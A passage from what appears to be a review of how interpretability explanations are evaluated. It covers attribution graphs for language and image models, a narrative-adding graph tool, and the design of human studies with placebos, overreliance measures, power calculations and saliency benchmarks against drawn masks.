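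They also repeated the capital questions with neurons in place of transcoder features. GPT-5 mini put 60.2% of the features in the pruned graphs into groups but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, the Vermont group appeared with features but not with neurons. These results support the move away from neurons after the warning by Bolukbasi and colleagues, at least for a method that relies on short descriptions. However, GPT-5 mini still bases its descriptions on a handful of top passages, so the problem they warned about could also affect features.

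### High scores for labels that explain nothing

Arithmetic was a harder test. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths at once, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers to see whether it would reveal this kind of structure.

It produced 1,885 supernodes, which a language model categorised by their names. The language model classed 65% as naming something visible in the text, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% as promoting a number. Only 12 supernodes, less than 1%, named anything like a step in a calculation. Other labels included "year digits" and "digits and currency". A person reading such a graph would learn that the input contained numbers and that the model was about to produce one.

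The same labels scored well on the automatic tests. On 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time and the right passages 70%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. A group called "plus sign" can score well even if it explains nothing about how the model adds, which limits what the comparison with human annotators can show.

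The top passages may be part of the problem, because ordinary text contains dates, prices and page numbers, so a feature that helps with addition may look like a feature for years. Lindsey and colleagues used a more suitable display for arithmetic, a grid showing how active a feature was for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums that end in 5 makes a regular pattern on this grid. Gemma may also add differently from Claude, so the method did not necessarily miss the same two paths. Even so, labels like these could hardly have revealed any other way of adding.

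### Checking a graph against the original model

Mazur and colleagues give the most detailed account of how much their graphs leave out. They study FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns a written prompt into an image in four steps. Each graph explains the activity of one feature, such as one that responds to red regions, at one position and step. For features on the image side of the model, a typical graph started with about 10,000 nodes. The software summed each feature's contributions across all positions, which left about 900 nodes, then pruned these to about 310. This sum can hide a feature that helps in one part of the picture and hurts in another, so the software keeps a map of where each feature was active.

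One of their checks compares the sum of the contributions in the graph with the value that the graph explains. Before any reduction, the two match exactly, apart from a known constant. If the value is 50 and the remaining contributions add up to 45, the error is 10%. For image features, the median error was 6.5% before pruning and 10.9% after it, but the sum includes error nodes, which pruning never removes. Readable features accounted for only 46% of the value on average, and error nodes for 30%. Mazur and colleagues advise readers to treat such a graph as accounting for roughly half of the value. For features on the text side, readable features accounted for 84%.

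A graph's numbers can add up even if the graph is wrong about the original model. To test whether the graphs matched the model, the researchers removed the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs from the original model, one at a time. Each time, they measured how much the other 29 changed and compared the results with the graph's predictions. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features, and the lowest for any graph was 0.32. Ameisen and colleagues reported an average of 0.72 for a language model in a similar test. The graphs therefore predict reasonably well which effects are large, but they make many errors in the order of the effects.

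However, this test used the graphs before the software summed them across positions and pruned them, so it doesn't directly test the version that a person reads. It also compared only the size of each effect, not its direction, so it could miss a feature that the graph wrongly shows as supporting another.

The researchers came closest to testing the readable version when they used it to plan interventions. FLUX tends to paint some objects red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as with a white stop sign. Suppressing the main feature for red produced the requested colour in 56.2% of images, up from 36.2% without suppression. The researchers then suppressed three more features along with it, chosen either from the graph or by a simpler rule that picks features often active at the same time as the red one.

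| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

A single person compared every image with its unchanged version, without knowing which features the researchers had suppressed, so that the graph's predictions would not bias the judgement. The graph's advantage in colour over the simpler rule was not statistically significant, but the graph destroyed fewer objects. The gap in destroyed objects was smaller when a vision-language model judged the same images.

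Another experiment shows why readers need to see negative connections. In one graph, a feature active on the word "dog" appeared to block features for cats. Strongly suppressing the dog features turned a dog into a cat in only 2.8% of images, and reversing the blocking feature alone never did. Doing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The researchers caution that because the strengths differed between conditions, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the blocking feature's effect. But without negative connections in the graph, they would have had no reason to try reversing that feature.

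The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find such cases. They say they kept a graph because it suggested a testable hypothesis, not because the later intervention worked. The examples show that a skilled person can get a useful prediction from a reduced graph, but not how often a typical graph would provide one.

### Adding a written story

People who did not build a graph may need more help to read it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that adds a written narrative to its graphs. The application explains OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes the narrative from a picture of the graph and a summary of its data. Users can also open a smaller view of only one feature's connections. Other pages show a heatmap of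 the input tokens and a comparison of the prompt with known task types.

Eidt and Feldhus tested the application with 18 undergraduate computer science students, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the three pages. Novices scored 95% on average, people with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.23). They conclude that the application reduced barriers for people with less experience.

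The study can't support that conclusion, because it reports no comparison group that used the graphs without the narratives. Almost everyone answered almost everything correctly, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal differences. With 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the upper end would mean a large advantage for experts.

The interviews are more informative about the graphs. Participants often found the main graph overwhelming and called the smaller view very clear. They also relied on the person running the session for context, so the high scores may partly reflect that help. Their preference for the smaller view is a good reason to offer it, but the researchers did not test whether people who used it understood the model better or missed something that only the full graph showed.

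A narrative can also add claims that the graph doesn't support. To guard against this, Eidt and Feldhus have Qwen2.5-VL split its own text into separate claims, which a program compares with the data where it can. Qwen2.5-VL judges the plausibility of claims that are too general for the program to check. This process approved 297 of the 308 claims (96%) in the narratives about graphs. Eidt and Feldhus give the model strict rules to limit the risk that it approves its own mistakes.

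The published example shows that the risk remains. According to the narrative for the prompt "The capital of France is", high activity in the last layers suggested strong confidence in the answer. The checker approved this claim because late layers generally combine information to produce the output. That would also be true for a prompt on which the model had low confidence. The checker could have tested the claim by looking up the probability OLMo-2 assigned to "Paris".

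## How a human validation step is designed and scored

Researchers often can't interpret a good score on an explanation task because they have nothing to compare it with. Eidt and Feldhus, for example, had no group that read the graphs without the written narratives. A team designing its own validation step can plan such comparisons in advance. The protocol below is for a team that wants to know whether its reviewers can rely on masks like the engineer's. It combines precautions from several studies, none of which took all of them.

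1. State the claim to be checked, such as "reviewers who see the mask can tell whether the classifier relies on the background". The claim determines the task and the right answers, and a team that chooses it after seeing the results can usually find one that fits.
2. Fix the threshold on separate photographs, because a cut-off chosen on the test photographs fits them partly by luck. Choose the cut-off with which pilot reviewers answer best, not the one that best fits the bird's outline.
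3. Randomly assign reviewers to see no explanation, the full map, the mask, or a placebo, which looks like an explanation but says nothing about how the model handled the case. The first group shows whether explanations help at all, the second what the reduction costs, and the placebo group whether the content of the explanation matters.
4. Include cases in which the model is wrong, since otherwise a reviewer who accepts everything gets a perfect score. The claim above also calls for some classifiers that are known to rely on the background and some that don't.
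5. Repeat the test at several thresholds, because a mask may help at one cut-off and mislead at a stricter one.
6. Remove from the photograph what the mask hides, and run the model again. If the output changes, the mask may have left out something that mattered, whatever the reviewers thought of it.
7. Measure accuracy, time, confidence and overreliance. An explanation can slow people down or make them more confident without making them more accurate, and a good average can hide a rise in overreliance.

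### Matching the task to the claim

The food study by Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in both a simulation task and a real decision. In the simulation task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers and were right 64% of the time with either kind. In the decision task, 102 people judged the food themselves, and overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between the explanations. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the list of ingredients. A team that had run only the simulation task would have missed this difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

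The researchers suspect that a simulation task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. In a small follow-up consistent with this, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the simulation task. Reviewers who have to explain their reasoning aloud during a test may therefore be more careful than they will be at work.

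A simulation task, in which people predict the model's output, is the right choice when the claim is about understanding the model. If people see an explanation while they predict, it may give the answer away. In the extreme case, a map that merely encoded the model's answer would allow perfect predictions without any understanding. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) therefore showed explanations only during training. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted the outputs for seven new photographs without explanations.

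To score an explanation method, the researchers divided people's accuracy after training with it by people's accuracy after training without any explanation:

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

A score of 1 means no benefit. The researchers ran three tasks, each with about 30 people per condition. The first used a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the first and third tasks, they chose photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The table shows the utility of four of the seven kinds of map.

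| Map shown in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy on wolves and huskies rose from 62% to 82% with Grad-CAM, but no method helped on foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows which regions influenced the model but not which features in those regions mattered. Knowing that the model used the ears doesn't help much if both species have similar ears and the viewer can't tell which detail mattered. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike, but that pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

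The researchers also tested whether simpler maps are more useful, measuring simplicity by how far software could compress each map. The simplest maps were the most useful on wolves and huskies, but the result on leaves was inconclusive. Simplicity did not explain why the maps failed on foxes, so a stricter threshold would not necessarily have helped there.

### What a placebo reveals

The control map in the first row of the table marks conspicuous parts of a photograph without using the model. Colin and colleagues included it because any map might make people pay closer attention. It did not improve their predictions, so the benefit of the real maps probably came from their content. The researchers conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but with groups of this size, scores of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 are too close to 1 to show that.

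A placebo can also expose clues outside the explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people pairs of bar charts, each explaining a model that predicts Airbnb listing prices. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Some participants saw SHAP values or the weights of a simple model (ridge or lasso regression), while others saw random values as a placebo. The models used either 19 features or a sparser set that included eight more.

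| Explanation | 19 features | Sparser set |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random bars, a placebo containing no information about the models, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the sparser set. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people chose the model with the lower displayed error figure, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with the sparser set, which is close to the results. On the sparser set, SHAP seems to add almost 20 percentage points compared with a coin toss, but it adds about 9 compared with the placebo, and people shown ridge did worse than those shown the placebo.

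A placebo also shows whether people feel more confident merely because they have something to read. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people judged how large a model's error was from its features, SHAP values and accuracy figures. Some also read a text that a language model had written about the case, while others read a placebo, a text written about a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. These differences were not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out that the right text improves accuracy. Confidence was higher with the right text than without one (p = 0.002). It also seemed higher with the wrong text, but this difference just missed significance (p = 0.051).

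*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends including a group that sees no explanations, especially when it is unclear whether explanations have any effect. This is often unclear, since only about half of the studies that compared explanations with none, or with random ones, found that explanations increased trust, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that placebo explanations are still rare.

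The easiest placebo for a mask is a mask from another photograph. But many photographs show the bird in the middle, so the swapped mask may still cover much of it. A stricter placebo is a mask of the bird's outline made without the classifier. If reviewers do equally well with that, they learn nothing useful about the classifier from the real mask.

Each participant should be in only one group, because someone who has seen the full map of a photograph knows what its mask leaves out. Colin and colleagues followed this rule, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did too, with five groups, including one that saw only the AI's answer.

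### Testing whether people can reject a wrong answer

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that researchers who hope explanations will increase trust tend to emphasise recognising correct predictions and neglect recognising wrong ones. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues used two tasks to test whether people could do both. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and indicated how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was correct.

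The second task reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, because people have to compare four explanations instead of finding reasons to accept one. The researchers also hid the class names and used bird species that few laypeople can identify, to stop people from answering from prior knowledge.

The studies compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be easier to explain. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of a picture, ProtoPNet compares the picture with typical patches from its training photographs, and ProtoTree makes such comparisons one after another in a decision tree. Each study had 50 participants. The table shows the results for birds.

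| Explanation | Accepted a right prediction | Accepted a wrong prediction | Chose the right answer of four, model right | Chose the right answer of four, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

People who saw Grad-CAM maps accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When they compared four maps, their accuracy was high if the model was right, but close to the 25% expected from guessing if it was wrong. An experiment without wrong predictions would have made Grad-CAM look the best of the four methods by a wide margin.

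Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They can't tell how much of it the explanations caused, because no group did the agreement task without explanations. People may accept about two thirds of an AI's predictions with or without explanations.

Kim and colleagues also simplified two of the explanations after pilot studies. A full ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, which overwhelmed people, so participants made only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that an evaluation should measure complexity, and that removing it makes the comparison unfair. In the protocol's terms, Kim and colleagues tested a reduced view without a full view for comparison, so ProtoTree's low score could come from the method or from what they left out.

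### Several thresholds and the hidden part

A team can test several thresholds without showing anyone the same photograph twice. Dinu and colleagues gave each participant ten pairs of charts with ten different thresholds, from the single most important feature to the top 19. They found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. But they tested only one task, in which most explanations barely helped, so the result doesn't show that the threshold is unimportant for masks. If the team names its main threshold in advance and treats the others as checks, it can't just report whichever worked best.

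The sixth step needs no participants. Suppose the engineer's classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "waterbird", and the mask shows only the bird. She replaces everything outside the mask with plain grey, and the score falls to 0.5. The hidden part seems to matter, and a reviewer who inferred from the mask that the classifier relied only on the bird would be wrong. If the score stays at 0.9, the bird alone is enough for this output. The water might also be enough without the bird, which she could test by covering the bird instead.

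As in other removal tests, the unfamiliar grey can itself lower the score. The engineer can repeat the test with a blurred background and with one from another photograph, and rely on the result only if all three versions agree. For the same reason, Colin and colleagues warn that removal tests favour explanation methods that use the same filling internally. In ROAR, a variant they describe, researchers retrain the model after each removal so that incomplete pictures no longer look unusual, but this tests the retrained model instead of the one the engineer wants to understand.

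### How many people a test needs

Suppose that reviewers answer 60% of the questions correctly without an explanation, and that the team wants to detect an improvement to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called the power of the test. If every judgement is independent, a standard formula gives the number of judgements per group:

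n = (1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. This gives

n = (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01 ≈ 356

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m judgements and any two of those judgements have a correlation of r, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The team needs about 1,032 judgements per group, which takes 52 people, or 208 people across the protocol's four groups.

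Giving each person more photographs helps only a little: with 40 judgements each, the team still needs 44 people per group, and no number of judgements brings this below 36. Measuring overreliance requires a larger sample, because only the cases in which the model is wrong count. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30% takes 100 people per group if the model is wrong in 5 of the 20 cases, and 68 if it is wrong in 10. Comparing the mask with each of the other three groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the three comparisons raises the requirement for overall accuracy from 52 to 69 people per group.

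These calculations account for differences between people but not between photographs. Dinu and colleagues estimated both and found that the cases differed more than the people. A test with 200 people and only five photographs could therefore give a precise answer about those five photographs but little information about others. The team should draw each person's cases from a large pool and use a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between cases.

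By this standard, many published experiments are small. Kim and colleagues call their 50 participants per study a relatively small sample. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per condition, who made 21 judgements each. With a correlation of 0.1, that is enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points with 80% power. They could easily have missed a smaller benefit in the fox task.

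### Scoring against masks that people draw

Because tests with people are slow, researchers often collect human judgements once, as outlines of the relevant part of each picture, and score every later explanation against them. The usual overlap scores require a threshold. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, avoid this by comparing values pixel by pixel. They asked ten people to mark the areas of each picture that best represented the object, and gave each pixel a value that rises with the number of people who selected it. Their score is based on the average difference between these values and the saliency map:

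mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here sᵢ and hᵢ are the values of the saliency map and the human mask at pixel i, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and N is the number of pixels.

In the ten-region example, one model had almost half its attribution on the background and the other had none there, but a cut-off at half the maximum produced the same mask for both. If ten, eight and six of the annotators selected the three bird regions and nobody selected the background, the error is 0.21 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. This score therefore distinguishes the models without a threshold.

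Agreement between an explanation map and a human mask measures plausibility, because the people who draw the mask mark what they consider relevant without knowing what the model computes. The score therefore counts a difference between the map and the mask as a defect of the explanation, even if the map is faithful and the fault lies in the model. In the benchmark by Mohseni and colleagues, a map gains no credit for marking the background, since the researchers cut the masks to the exact outline of the object to remove careless drawing. They state that the benchmark is not meant to measure fidelity to the model.

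The size of the object also affects the score, so scores for small and large objects are hard to compare. According to the paper, a map that doesn't overlap with the human mask at all has an error of 1. If the average covers the whole picture, this is true only when the map and the mask together fill it. If a bird takes up 10% of the picture and the map marks a different 10%, the error would be 0.2.

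Mohseni and colleagues also had 200 people rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated moderately with the score from the ten-person masks (0.43) and less with a score from plain object outlines (0.27). Nobody gave a rating below 3, even for some maps that marked only one of several animals and scored below 0.3 on both measures. Much like the participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, raters were less critical of maps that included background than of maps that missed part of the animal. They also rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference the scores did not account for. A team that relies on ratings will therefore favour smooth maps that extend beyond the animal, and it may overlook a classifier's use of the background.

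Radiologists' outlines are more expert, but they have the same limitation. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from seven methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two gives a realistic standard for the maps, since experts don't draw identical outlines. The researchers set the maps' thresholds with Otsu's method, then repeated the analysis with thresholds tuned on validation images and reached similar conclusions.

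Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group's. The researchers also measured the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the outline. This score needs no threshold, and Grad-CAM's was 29.4% worse than the radiologists'. The choice of score affected the results for individual findings. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly better than theirs for any finding.

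The model detected support devices, such as tubes, very well. Its AUROC was 0.969, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a device than to one without. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The model may have used other signs that usually accompany a device, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the model used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is responsible. Removing the device from the X-ray and running the model again would help to find out.

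Later papers still use such scores. *MedicalPatchNet* reports the hit rate on the same collection of outlines. *HybridCATNet*, a paper on pneumonia detection, reports an average IoU of 0.812 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' masks, and a rating of 4.6 out of 5 from clinicians. It treats these figures as evidence that the maps are fit for clinical assessment. The figures are good evidence that the maps look right to radiologists, but they don't show that the model uses the highlighted areas, or that a doctor with the maps would notice when the model is wrong.

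### Mathematical scores and what people can do

Some scores test the model directly, without human masks. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, while the insertion test restores them to a blurred picture and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises. Colin and colleagues compared their utility scores with deletion scores and found at best a weak relationship, perhaps a negative one. A map can therefore do well on such a test without helping people predict what the model will do.

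*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, abilities and mathematical scores in one experiment. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 174 people to detect a small to medium difference between three groups, and analysed the answers of 166, nearly all of whom had a degree in information or communication technology. One group saw maps from Grad-CAM, one from LIME and one from guided backpropagation. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the classifier would recognise that kind of object, and predicted which of six new photographs it would classify correctly.

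The three kinds of evaluation disagreed:

- Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.
- People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME.
- Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven mathematical scores, including deletion, and Grad-CAM on only two.

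The mathematical scores were also inconsistent with one another. Two of them measure how concise a map is, and Grad-CAM ranked first of the three methods on one and last on the other.

Kares and colleagues then examined whether people made better estimates for objects whose maps had better scores. This was sometimes true for deletion and for the share of the attribution inside a box around the object. For other scores, people's estimates were often worse when the score was better, as with insertion scores for LIME. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found a weak relationship between box-based scores and people's decisions on ImageNet and dog photographs, which is another reason not to rely on any one of these scores.

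These relationships are uncertain because they rest on only 12 kinds of object. One kind that was hard to judge for an unrelated reason could have produced several of them. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between kinds of object, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The comparison between the methods is more reliable, since the researchers assigned people to them at random. However, every group saw maps, so the experiment shows that people did better with Grad-CAM than with LIME but not that either map helped them.
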